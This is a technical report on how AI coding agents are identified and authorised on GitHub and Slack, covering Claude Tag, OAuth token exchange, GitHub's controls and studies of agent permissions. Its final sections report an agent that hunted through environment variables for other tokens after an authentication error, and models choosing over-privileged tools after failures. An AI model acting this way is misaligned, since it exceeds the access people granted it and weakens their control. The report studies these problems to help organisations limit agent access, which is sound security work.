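When an agent changes a file that nobody asked it to touch, GitHub's history may show the developer's name, the agent's name, or both, depending on whose identity the agent used. That identity often also determines which repositories the agent could reach.

An agent that acts as the user has the user's rights, so it can't open a repository that the user can't. It also needs little setup because those rights already exist. But unless its access token is restricted, the agent can do everything else the user can. It can also be hard to tell afterwards which of them did the work. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), warns that services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log one from the user.

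An agent with its own identity has a separate account, and an administrator decides what that account can reach. The company can look up what the account did and disable it without locking any user out. But the account's permissions may differ from those of the person giving the agent a task, so the agent may give that person access they shouldn't have, which is the confused deputy problem.

### Claude Tag's own account

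Claude Tag, which is in public beta, is Anthropic's version of Claude for Slack. When someone mentions @Claude in a channel and gives it a task, Claude does the work in a sandbox and replies in the thread. In channels, Claude has its own account in each system it uses. On GitHub, for example, it works as the Claude GitHub App.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for not having Claude act as a user in channels. First, Claude may do scheduled work long after the person who requested it has logged off. Second, several people may be directing it at once, such as three engineers and a product manager fixing a bug together, so it isn't obvious whose permissions should apply. The first reason is much weaker, because Claude Code already runs scheduled tasks through one developer's GitHub connection, so a user's absence doesn't require a separate identity.

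The person who connects GitHub to Claude Tag must own both the company's GitHub and Claude organisations. This avoids one weakness of `/web-setup`, which a developer can use without the GitHub owner's agreement. Administrators then choose which repositories Claude can use across all of Slack, in one workspace (a company's or division's Slack site), or in one channel. They can pick repositories individually, put them in a bundle (a reusable set of repositories and other connections), or select every repository in an account, including any created later.

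A channel manager can add only repositories that they administer on GitHub to a channel. Anthropic describes no such condition for Owners of the Claude organisation or people with the Claude Tag Admin permission, so they could apparently give a channel access to a repository that they can't open themselves.

In the running example, the employer might give an engineering channel access to the repository with the bug and a private finance channel access to the payroll repository. A session starts without any code, and Claude clones a repository when a request names it. GitHub limits the app to the 5 repositories in its installation, but the list for each channel is in Anthropic's settings, so Anthropic's software presumably has to enforce it.

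### Access that depends on the channel

According to Anthropic, what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked", so everyone who can use Claude in a channel gets the same access through it. If the employer grants the payroll repository to a channel that includes the developer, the developer can have Claude read it, even though GitHub wouldn't let them open it. Anthropic calls this "unusual" but considers it necessary for agents that work with whole teams. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls it "authorization laundering" and treats it as a confused deputy problem.

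The Alliance's criticism applies wherever a channel's members and a repository's authorised users differ. An administrator who grants a repository to a channel has arguably decided that its members may use it through Claude, but companies manage Slack channels less carefully than repositories. People join channels for many reasons, and a colleague who invites someone to discuss a bug may not realise that the invitation also gives access to code. Cognition's Devin has a similar problem, since everyone in a Devin organisation shares its access.

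Anthropic says administrators can limit each channel to the access its least-privileged member should have. In June, it also planned an optional check that would let Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allowed it. This would solve the problem for individual requests, but the current documentation still describes access that doesn't depend on the requester.

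By default, anyone in a Slack channel where Claude has been added can give it work, but on the Enterprise plan an administrator can limit this to people with certain roles. Claude can still read other people's messages as background but doesn't treat them as requests. However, Anthropic says that Claude can still reply to a post from an app or bot if it includes @Claude, so a form that copies customers' messages into Slack might pass on a request from someone who isn't allowed to make one.

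### What a separate identity makes easier

A company can withdraw Claude's access without changing any employee's account. Deleting a bundle removes its credentials everywhere they applied, although running sessions may keep them for a short time. If an agent acts as its users instead, an administrator might have to find and remove each person's connection.

The separate account also makes Claude's work easy to recognise on GitHub. Claude's pull requests link to the Slack thread where the work began, so a reviewer can usually find the person who requested it. But Anthropic provides no log of every task and its requester. Companies on the Enterprise plan can read session transcripts through another service. The list of Claude's network requests may be incomplete.

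Claude's GitHub account has a fixed set of permissions for automated jobs. It can start, cancel and rerun them, but it can't approve a job that is waiting for a person. It can also delete a job's logs, even though the account is supposed to make auditing easier. Administrators can't change these permissions. Adding a personal token doesn't change them either, because Claude's GitHub requests always go through the app. Users therefore can't get around the limits by giving the agent a broad token, as Cursor users have done.

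### Direct messages

In a one-to-one direct message, Claude uses the person's own Claude account and can work only in repositories connected to that account. Anthropic doesn't specify whether those repositories include every one that a token from `/web-setup` can reach.

The rule is clearer for GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. In a direct message, Claude adds a repository to the session only if both of these conditions hold:

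- The sender's GitHub account has push access to the repository.
- The company's installation of the GitHub App includes the repository.

Suppose the developer can open 3 of the 5 selected repositories and push to 2 of them. Claude could work in those 2 when the developer sends it a direct message. If an administrator has granted a channel access to all 5, the same developer could have Claude work in all of them by asking in that channel. Refusing a request in a direct message doesn't protect a repository if Claude will open it for the same person in a channel.

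The direct-message rule avoids the main weakness of each approach. The company's selection limits how much of the developer's access Claude can use, and the developer can't use Claude to access a repository they couldn't already change. Like Cursor's rule, the direct-message rule requires push access even for tasks that only involve reading code.

### Who can approve the agent's code

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so if an organisation requires an approval, two people normally have to be involved. Whether an agent acts as the user or under its own identity can change how many people are needed.

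Mistral's Vibe Code Web agent uses the user's token, and GitHub lists the user as the author of the pull request. The user therefore can't approve the agent's work, just as they couldn't approve their own. Commits also normally carry the user's name. The drawback is that a reviewer may not realise an agent wrote the code.

GitHub lists Copilot as the author of the agent's commits and the person who requested the work as a co-author. Each commit links to the session's log and is signed to show that nobody has altered it. The person who asked Copilot to create a pull request can't approve it, and Copilot can't approve or merge it either, so on a branch that requires one approval, a second person has to approve the change. GitHub doesn't explain whether this restriction also applies to a colleague who later asks Copilot to add to the pull request.

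Claude Tag does not stop the person who requested a change from approving it. GitHub lists the Claude GitHub App as the pull request's author, so the ban on self-approval covers only the app. Anthropic warns that on a branch requiring one approval, the requester can approve and merge the change alone. A developer could therefore avoid a second person's review by asking Claude to write the change, and so could an intruder who had taken over both the developer's Slack and GitHub accounts.

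| Product | Author that GitHub shows | Can the requester give the only required approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe Code Web | The user | No, because GitHub treats the user as the author |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Copilot, with the requester as co-author of its commits | No, because GitHub specifically prevents it |
| Claude Tag | The Claude GitHub App | Yes, unless the organisation adds another rule |

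An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation said that a pull request from a direct message would list the requester as its author, so GitHub would have stopped that person from approving it. Anthropic now lists Claude as the author in direct messages as well, which makes the agent's work easier to recognise but removes that protection.

Anthropic suggests two remedies, both of which the organisation has to set up on GitHub for every branch that Claude's pull requests target.

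The simpler option is to require two approvals. The requester can still give one, but someone else has to give the other. The rule also applies to code that people write themselves, so an ordinary pull request would need two reviewers besides its author. A small team might find this hard to manage.

The other option is to build an automated check that fails on Claude's pull requests until two people have approved them. Everyone else's pull requests pass the check automatically, so ordinary work isn't affected, but the organisation has to write and maintain the check. Claude can edit the files that define automated jobs, so whoever builds the check should make sure a pull request can't change the check that applies to it.

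With either remedy, Anthropic recommends that organisations cancel existing approvals whenever someone pushes new commits. Otherwise, two people could approve a harmless change and the requester could then have Claude add something else before merging.

GitHub can automatically apply its approval rule to the person who requested a Copilot pull request because it runs both the agent and the review system. When Claude opens a pull request from Slack, the link to the thread helps people find the requester, but GitHub's approval rule still treats Claude as the author. An agent from another company can have its own identity without weakening review only if the code host can also identify the requester and applies the rule to them.

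### When an agent answers a group

Acting as the user is especially risky when other people can read the agent's answers. South gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can look up salaries because the officer can. If a colleague's question leads it to include salaries in an answer, everyone in the channel sees them. The agent has then shown salaries to people who don't have the officer's permissions, even though it never exceeded those permissions itself.

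South recommends that an agent's permissions be consistent with those of the people who will see its output. In a group, this means using only the access that all members share. If a channel contains the developer, who can open 3 of the employer's 5 selected repositories, and a manager who can open all 5, Claude should use only those 3. If a contractor who can open just 1 of the 3 joins, Claude should use only that one.

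This rule is safe but inconvenient, since adding one person could stop Claude from helping everyone else. It also doesn't cover old messages that a new member may be able to read. South says there is no standard way to work out the shared permissions, and more detailed access-control systems could help but would be complicated to set up.

Claude uses its own account, so by default it does not expose the finance chief's private access. Anthropic warns administrators to connect a dedicated account to Claude, never a personal login, because everyone in the relevant channels can use whatever that account can reach. In June, Anthropic argued that a shared channel could never become "a side door into someone's private documents" because Claude used no personal credentials there.

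In channels, Claude can now use tools that the requester has connected to their own Claude account, such as a calendar or email. It asks the requester for permission first, uses the tools only for that person's requests, and records the work under their name. Other people's messages in the thread can't trigger the use of these tools, and Claude is designed to treat those messages as information, not instructions.

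This brings back the finance chief's problem, though with more controls. If the officer asks Claude about the budget, the answer may still contain salaries. The officer can choose to review every answer before Claude posts it. Otherwise, Claude holds back only answers that an automated check flags as sensitive, and pay is one of the topics the check covers. But Anthropic says the check doesn't account for whether the other members have the same access, so it might miss ordinary-looking information that one of them isn't supposed to see. Enterprise administrators can require human review of every answer, but they can't turn off personal connections in channels altogether.

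Anthropic takes the audience into account more directly when a channel includes a guest, such as a contractor from outside the company. By default, Claude doesn't work in these channels. Administrators can instead choose "Channel only", which removes access inherited from the workspace or organisation but still lets a guest have Claude use any repository granted directly to the channel. Under every setting, Claude won't search the rest of Slack while a guest is present, partly because it might find messages the guest can't read. Anthropic doesn't mention checking whether the guest's own GitHub account has access to the channel's repositories.

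### A token that identifies both

A service could accept a token that identifies both the user and the agent, so that it doesn't have to choose between them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way to request such a token. It distinguishes impersonation, in which a service can't tell the agent from the user, from delegation, in which the agent represents the user but keeps its own identity.

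For a coding agent, the exchange could work like this:

1. The agent asks an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, for a new token. It sends a `subject_token` that identifies the developer and an `actor_token` that identifies the agent. It can also request narrower scopes and name the service where it will use the new token.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this developer. The developer's token can include a `may_act` claim, which is a statement that a particular agent is allowed to do so.
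3. The server issues a token that identifies the developer as the subject and the agent as the current actor.

The important part of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "coding-agent@example.com"
  },
  "scope": "contents:write"
}
```

A service that receives this token can record that the agent changed the code on the developer's behalf. It could also require both the developer and the agent to have access, which would prevent the confused deputy problem. But the standard doesn't specify what either may do, so a service that checks only the agent's rights could still let the developer into the payroll repository.

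The `actor_token` is optional. If the agent leaves it out, the server can issue only an impersonation token.

GitHub's user access tokens already achieve some of this, since they depend on the rights of both the user and the app and leave a record of both. But when several agents share an app registration, the app's identity doesn't show which agent was acting, as McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. Cursor, for example, uses one GitHub App for its cloud agents and its code reviewer.

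Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that agents should have their own identities but act only when a user has delegated authority to them. This combines the two positions and directly conflicts with Anthropic's design for channels, where scheduled work uses the channel's access instead of a person's. Anthropic could reply that an administrator has authorised the work, but that doesn't establish that the person who scheduled the work was entitled to see the results.

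Token exchange also doesn't solve the problem of shared channels, because the token in the example has one subject, while a channel may have fifty members with different rights. South says no widely used protocol supports an agent that serves several people in this way.

### When one agent delegates to another

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a coding agent that asks a ticketing agent to do something for the same developer. With token exchange, the new token would still identify the developer as the subject. It would list the ticketing agent as the current actor and, one level deeper, the coding agent as an earlier actor.

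The record can be used to trace the work back to the developer, but it doesn't limit what the ticketing agent can do. According to Jones and colleagues, services must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. Suppose the employer has barred the coding agent from the payroll repository but allows the ticketing agent to use it. The coding agent could ask the ticketing agent to fetch the code. If the developer also has access, the service would check only the developer and the ticketing agent, and might allow the request. The coding agent would then have used the ticketing agent as a confused deputy to get code it was barred from.

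To prevent this, each agent should pass on only part of its own access, a practice called scope attenuation. A coding agent with write access to one repository might let a ticketing agent create issues there but not read the code. South describes two ways to do this. The coding agent can ask the authorisation server for a narrower token, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay at each step. It can also use a token format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the server.

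Copies of a token that an agent makes without contacting the server are harder to cancel. If the developer withdraws the coding agent's access, the ticketing agent may still have a working copy and may have passed another to a third agent. Token exchange doesn't fully solve this, because cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens issued from it. South suggests capping the number of operations a token allows, to limit the harm an agent can do before the cancellation takes effect.

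Ibrahim and Li think tokens are a poor basis for these chains because their contents don't change after the server issues them. They would have the service check the current delegations each time an agent makes a request. A delegation could expire after ten seconds or apply only on secure hardware. Checking every request should make it easier to withdraw access during a task, but services would have to change how they decide what to allow. Token exchange, by comparison, mostly extends a system they already use.

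### Proposed standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received many proposals for agents. Individuals can submit drafts, which expire after six months unless the authors renew them. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to develop it, but the draft isn't yet a standard.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes that an application identify the particular agent when it asks for the user's approval. The resulting token would record the path from the user through the application to the agent. McGuinness proposes a consistent way to describe actors in different kinds of token, including whether an actor is an AI agent or some other program. He lets each service decide whether an agent may act for a user.

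*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the record at each handoff in a chain of agents. Some versions would disclose the whole chain to the service, and others only part of it. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) would combine such chains with evidence of what the user agreed to.

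*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) takes a more modest approach. It explains how to use existing standards for agents and where those standards fall short. Employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta helped write it, and it is the only one of these five drafts with a recorded adoption by a working group.

| Proposal | Latest version of the draft | Status |
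|---|---|---|
| Thilina and Dissanayaka | August 2025 | Expired in February 2026 |
| McGuinness | April 2026 | Individual draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed |
| Prasad and colleagues | June 2026 | Individual draft, due to expire on 17 December 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | July 2026 | Individual draft, due to expire on 7 January 2027 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | July 2026 | Adopted by a working group, which by September 2026 had replaced it with a draft under a new name |

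The number of proposals has become a problem. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record a June meeting of the OAuth working group where George Fletcher reported that he had used Claude to search for drafts about agents and delegation and found 32 from the previous six months. Seven dealt mainly with how delegation should work. Fletcher said there were too many for one person to read, and wondered how many described systems in use.

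Another participant, Bjorn Hjelm, complained that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem. Fletcher thought agents would need a better way to represent delegation than a token with one subject and one actor. Pieter Kasselman, the lead author of the adopted draft, wanted to separate practical improvements to existing OAuth systems from longer-term changes that could take nearly a decade.

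## How can developers and organisations narrow access today?

Suppose a team of six on Anthropic's Team plan keeps 30 private repositories in one GitHub organisation and wants Claude Code to work in only 2 of them, a website and its server. The team can limit cloud sessions to those 2 with a few settings on GitHub and in Claude, but some tokens bypass these settings.

### An agent in 2 of 30 repositories

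An owner of the GitHub organisation installs the Claude GitHub App, chooses "Only select repositories" and selects the 2 repositories. In Claude, an Owner turns on the GitHub connector. Members of a Team plan don't see the GitHub sign-in button until this is done. The Owner leaves Quick setup off, which hides `/web-setup`, the command that sends a developer's `gh` login to the cloud. Each developer then connects to GitHub in the browser.

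The developers can check the result in Claude Code's menu. With a browser connection, a private repository appears there only if the app's installation includes it, so each developer should see 2 of the organisation's 30. Anyone who sees more may have run `/web-setup` earlier, and should disconnect GitHub in Claude and reconnect through the browser, because Anthropic doesn't state whether turning Quick setup off removes tokens that members have already sent.

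The code in the other 28 repositories can still reach Anthropic's servers, because `claude --cloud` uploads a developer's local copy if the app isn't installed on the repository. Companies that use custom roles can withhold permission to start cloud sessions, but then the developer couldn't use the agent in the 2 chosen repositories either.

Similarly, in an organisation that uses Copilot, owners can choose in GitHub's settings which repositories the agent can work in. They can also block a sensitive repository for everybody.

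### Branch rules and reviews

The app can push to any unprotected branch in the two repositories, so the team also needs a GitHub ruleset, which sets conditions on changing branches. GitHub suggests that companies adopting Copilot label the agent's repositories with a custom property and apply a ruleset to all repositories with that label. The team could do the same for Claude Code. If it later gives the agent access to a third repository, adding the label applies the same ruleset there.

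The rules for the main branch should require a pull request, passing tests and approval from someone other than the person who gave the agent its task. If pull requests appear under the agent's name, ensuring that independent approval requires the second approval or the extra check that Anthropic recommends for Claude Tag.

Some files need more protection than the rest of the code. `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` contain standing instructions for agents, `mcp.json` connects them to outside tools, and workflow files define automated jobs. A harmful change to one of these could affect every later session. GitHub recommends rules that require a person to review changes to these files. A team could name two members as the reviewers in its CODEOWNERS file.

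The owner should also make the default token for automated jobs read-only, since an agent's push can start those jobs. Anyone who can edit a workflow file can still request more permissions in it, so reviewers need to check for such requests too.

### When a personal token is unavoidable

Sometimes the provider's own token doesn't allow a task the agent needs to do, as when Cursor's agents couldn't open issues. If a personal token is needed instead, the safest kind is a fine-grained one. In this example, the person creating it chooses the organisation as the resource owner, selects the 2 repositories, and grants write access to contents and pull requests, and to issues if the agent needs it.

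Six people filling in this form could easily choose different settings for their tokens. GitHub lets a team lead share a link that fills in the organisation, expiry and permissions. If the link doesn't specify an expiry, the form suggests 30 days or less. Each developer still has to choose the 2 repositories, because the link can't fill them in.

Fine-grained tokens can't access GitHub's package registry or the Checks API, which programs use to report test results. If the agent needs either one, the team can create a separate GitHub account for the agent. An owner invites that account to the 2 repositories as an outside collaborator, and the team creates a classic token from the account. The token isn't limited to a list of repositories, but the account can open only those 2 private ones, so the token can't open any other private repositories.

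The separate account has the confused deputy problem, because anyone who can direct the agent can use the account's access. This does little harm if all six developers can already change both repositories, but it would matter if a contractor joined with access to only one. For any long-lived connection, GitHub recommends a GitHub App over either kind of personal access token.

### Sending a narrower token with `/web-setup`

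Developers on the Pro and Max plans can probably use `/web-setup` to send a fine-grained token instead of their full login. The command sends whatever `gh auth token` prints. According to GitHub's *gh-auth-token* (2026), this is the token `gh` uses, and `gh` accepts fine-grained tokens. GitHub would then enforce the token's limits on cloud sessions too.

GitHub's *gh auth login* warns that storing a fine-grained token as the ordinary login may cause confusing behaviour, and recommends the `GH_TOKEN` variable instead. As GitHub's *gh environment* explains, `gh` uses the variable in preference to a stored login. A developer could therefore do the following:

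1. Create a fine-grained token for the 2 repositories.
2. Set `GH_TOKEN` to that token in a terminal.
3. Run `gh repo view` on one of the 2 repositories and on one of the other 28. The second command should fail.
4. Start Claude Code from the same terminal, run `/web-setup` and confirm.

No one seems to have published a test of the whole procedure, so the third step is worth doing. The developer should also check the repository menu afterwards. Running `/web-setup` later from a terminal without the variable would presumably send the full login again.

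Developers can't narrow a browser login to `gh` enough to help. `gh` has a command for removing scopes, but it doesn't remove the broad `repo` scope, according to GitHub's *gh-auth-refresh* (2026).

Developers can now make the browser login expire. In August, GitHub (2026) introduced OAuth app tokens that last eight hours and come with a six-month refresh token. `gh` added them as an option in October, with `gh auth login --expiring`. GitHub's release notes, collected in Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), warn that any program that stores the output of `gh auth token` will eventually hold an expired token. `/web-setup` stores that output, so cloud sessions would presumably lose access within eight hours unless Anthropic can also refresh the token. That might suit an afternoon's work, but it would break scheduled tasks. The token still reaches all 30 repositories until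 it expires.

### Which controls apply to which tokens

GitHub gives organisations a separate control for almost every kind of token. An owner who turns one on may reasonably but mistakenly think it covers the other kinds of token.

With OAuth app restrictions on, an organisation's owners must approve each OAuth app before it can access the organisation's private resources. New organisations have these restrictions on by default, according to GitHub's *About OAuth app access restrictions*. Without them, any OAuth app that a member authorises can access those resources, so owners of older organisations should check the setting. If owners turn restrictions off and later back on, previously approved apps automatically regain access.

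These restrictions don't stop the GitHub CLI. GitHub's *Privileged OAuth apps* lists it with 13 other programs that users can authorise even if their organisation restricts OAuth apps. The exemption makes sense for a program that GitHub wrote and developers run on their own machines, but `/web-setup` copies the CLI's token to Anthropic, and GitHub has no obvious reason to treat the copy differently. An agent that an organisation never approved can therefore open its private code, even if the organisation approves every OAuth app by hand.

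Owners can also ban classic personal access tokens, which are very broad. GitHub then rejects them with an error and tells the user to use a GitHub App, an OAuth app or a fine-grained token. A synced browser login still works under the ban because it is an OAuth app token.

Owners can also require approval of each fine-grained token, but GitHub approves owners' own requests automatically. In a small team where all six people are owners, this control would never stop anyone. If classic tokens are still allowed, requiring approval could also lead a developer in a hurry to choose one of those instead, even though it grants broader access.

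Organisations whose members log in through a company account can also use single sign-on to control access. A personal access token has to be authorised for the organisation before it works there, and GitHub's *Enterprise wide credential management tools for incident response* (2026) shows that OAuth tokens and SSH keys, another kind of login for Git, can also have authorisations. Single sign-on doesn't prevent token sync, because a developer who uses `gh` on the organisation's code has normally authorised that login already, and Anthropic receives the same token. However, an owner can withdraw the authorisation later.

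| Control | Tokens it restricts | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories selected for a GitHub App | That app's own tokens | OAuth app tokens and personal access tokens |
| OAuth app restrictions | Tokens of unapproved OAuth apps | The GitHub CLI's login, personal access tokens and GitHub Apps |
| Ban on classic tokens | Classic personal access tokens | Fine-grained tokens, OAuth app tokens and GitHub Apps |
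| Approval of fine-grained tokens | Fine-grained tokens | Classic tokens, OAuth app tokens and GitHub Apps |
| Single sign-on authorisation | Personal access tokens, OAuth tokens and SSH keys | Any of these that the user has already authorised |
| Quick setup turned off in Claude | `gh` tokens sent through the company's plan | Developers' personal Claude plans |

Owners can also limit who can request new apps. GitHub's *Controlling who can request apps for your organization is now generally available* (2026) describes settings that stop outside collaborators, or everyone, from making these requests. This mostly reduces the number of requests an owner has to review. It has no effect on the GitHub CLI, which needs no approval.

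For the team of six, Quick setup is the most useful control on token sync because it works before the token leaves the laptop. Without single sign-on, none of the GitHub controls in the table would stop a developer from running `/web-setup` on a personal plan with an ordinary browser login. The owner would have to rely on a written rule or reduce the developer's own access to the repositories.

### Disconnecting is different from revoking

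A developer who only wants to stop using cloud sessions need only disconnect GitHub on the connectors page in Claude's settings. Anthropic then deletes its copy of the credentials, whether they came from the browser or from `/web-setup`. The token remains valid on GitHub, and `gh` still works on the developer's laptop.

If someone may have stolen the token, the developer has to revoke it on GitHub, because disconnecting doesn't stop a stolen copy from working. For a browser login, this means revoking the "GitHub CLI" entry under Authorized OAuth Apps, which also signs `gh` out on the developer's own machines. To use cloud sessions again, they can log in to `gh` and repeat `/web-setup`, or switch to the browser connection.

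Revoking the CLI's entry wouldn't affect a personal access token, even one the developer had used with `gh`. The developer has to delete the token separately in GitHub's settings. Doing so also deletes any deploy key (a login for a single repository) created with the token. This removes one way for a thief to keep access, but it may break an automated system that relies on the key.

In February 2026, GitHub let enterprise owners withdraw single sign-on authorisations across the whole company at once. In June, it added the option of doing this for one user (*Self service credential revocation for incident response*, 2026). Since August, owners have also been able to choose one type of credential, such as OAuth app tokens (*Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, 2026). An administrator who learns that several developers have synced their logins can now revoke those tokens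 without affecting anyone's SSH keys. However, this would also revoke every other OAuth app token in the group they chose, including those for logins that nobody had synced.

GitHub's *Revoke authorizations or tokens* says organisation owners can take the same actions for their own organisation. They can usually only withdraw a token's authorisation, and can delete the token itself only if the company manages the developer's GitHub account. If a client withdrew authorisation from a freelancer's stolen token, the token would stop working for that client's repositories but would still open the freelancer's personal repositories, and any other client's, until the freelancer revoked it.

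### What the audit logs show

In GitHub's audit logs, the field `actor_is_agent` can mark an event as the work of an agent, `agent_session_id` links the events from one session, and `user` identifies a person. GitHub describes these fields in its guidance on Copilot and on outside agents, such as Claude and Codex, that people assign tasks to within GitHub. A company could use them to find agents that changed workflow files or bypassed a ruleset, or a user who suddenly started fifty sessions in a day.

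The logs record events such as commits, pull requests and policy changes, but not the agent's reasoning or the commands it ran. Enterprise administrators can find those in session transcripts on GitHub's website, but the transcripts cover only the last 28 days and can't be exported. An investigator who starts two months after a leak may therefore be able to tell which session pushed a change but not why.

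A synced login leaves a worse record because GitHub receives the GitHub CLI's token and presumably can't tell a cloud session's requests from the developer's own. GitHub also says that privileged apps appear in the user's security log but not in the organisation's audit log. An administrator would have to ask developers whether they have run `/web-setup`, and even a developer's log may show only that they once logged in to `gh`. If the session uses a GitHub App's token instead, the log at least records that an app was involved.

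Owners of a Claude Team or Enterprise organisation can see a list of connected GitHub accounts that members own and that have the Claude GitHub App installed. Anthropic doesn't describe the list as showing synced tokens or the repositories those tokens can reach.

### How often people narrow permissions

Few people seem to narrow permissions when the default is broad. Parkinson and colleagues, writing about AI agents, cite *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) as finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they should. That study covered automated jobs, not coding agents.

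Researchers searched a public archive of GitHub activity from 2019 to July 2021 for repositories where automated jobs had left a trace, and collected 447,238 workflow files from 213,854 repositories. At the time, a workflow could read and write to its repository unless its author added a `permissions` field. Only about 900 files, or 0.2%, had one, and the researchers counted the remaining 99.8% as over-privileged. Of those 900, only 62% limited the workflow to reading.

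This is strong evidence that people leave defaults alone, but weaker evidence of how much access the workflows needed. The study didn't test whether each workflow had to write to its repository, and its method favoured workflows that had done something visible there, which are more likely to need write access. Many developers had also had only months to learn about the finer permissions, which GitHub (2023) says it introduced in 2021.

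GitHub now gives workflows read-only access by default in new repositories and organisations, but in 2023 it said many workflows still had write access they didn't need. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of a sample of roughly 380 workflows had no `permissions` field. The paper counts all of these as having write access, but in a newer repository a missing field may mean read-only access.

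*Granite* (2025) uses a more direct method, estimating what access each job needs by looking at the components it uses. The study started with 12,915 jobs from 500 workflows in GitHub's most-starred repositories, but had to leave out 22.3% of them because its database didn't cover every component.

Developers can narrow a workflow's permissions using a tool GitHub announced in 2023, which monitors the workflow as it runs and recommends the minimum permissions. This works well for a job that does the same thing every night. A coding agent might fix a typo and then change the release process, so its past work is a much poorer guide to the permissions it will need next.

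## Can permissions be fitted to each task automatically?

A coding agent needs different permissions for different tasks. A fixed grant that covers every task gives the agent more access than most tasks need. A grant fitted to one task lacks permissions that some others need, and few people would create a new token for each task.

Researchers have proposed several ways for software to set an agent's permissions. They have mostly tested them on office tasks such as payments and email, so it is less clear how well they would work for code.

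### Asking the user

An agent could start with very little access and ask the user whenever it needs more, but users approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. Anthropic tested for carelessness by hiring 1,053 people for a coding exercise in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that each extra prompt makes people pay less attention to the next.

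The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But Claude Code's real users seem to look harder at bigger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so asking them once about a whole task may get a better answer than asking them about many individual commands.

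### Trusting the agent to choose

An organisation could instead grant broad access and rely on the agent to use as little of it as possible. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models do this, using 544 scenarios in eight areas, including coding, databases and healthcare. Each scenario had a task and six tools that could each complete it: three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task required.

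In one scenario, the task was to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools made the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and logs. Among the powerful tools, one edited the database directly and another used master credentials to update every company directory.

The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, though a second call would have worked. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

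Models mostly turned to powerful tools after something had failed. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Coding agents often run into errors. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. A search like this would probably find a classic personal access token that a user had saved in a cloud session's settings.

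General safety training didn't reliably reduce how often models chose over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues tried a method that made two small models refuse far more harmful requests, but one of them then chose over-privileged tools more often. Training models specifically to follow least privilege worked better, and cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose such tools to 27.0%.

Telling the model how powerful each tool is also helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenarios on eight models, labelling each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models simply tried all three ordinary tools once before turning to a powerful one.

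The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege possible and retry failed tools. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the scenarios without a powerful tool, compared with 18.8% originally. In the rest, it used a powerful tool or didn't finish.

A model can also avoid powerful tools by giving up. With no labels or extra instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the scenarios, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. All the tools were simulated, and newer models may well be better at both avoiding powerful tools and finishing the task. But the differences between models are a good reason to enforce limits outside the model, so that an organisation doesn't have to reconsider them whenever it changes models.

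### Choosing permissions from the task description

Task-based scoping sets the agent's permissions when someone assigns the work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, evaluated a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

1. A fixed list for each department sets the most its agents can have.
2. A classifier predicts from the task description which permissions the agent will need.
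3. A set of rules breaks up dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending requests to the internet, unless company policy allows that department to combine them.

The classifier is a language model with 355 million parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. It gives each permission a confidence score, and riskier permissions need a higher score. The recommended minimums are 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the safest.

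Noyan trained the classifier on 500 made-up tasks from a fictional company with six departments, and tested it on another 100. Each of the 15 permissions was weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk. The department lists alone removed 27.9% of the weighted access that an agent with all 15 permissions would have. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%.

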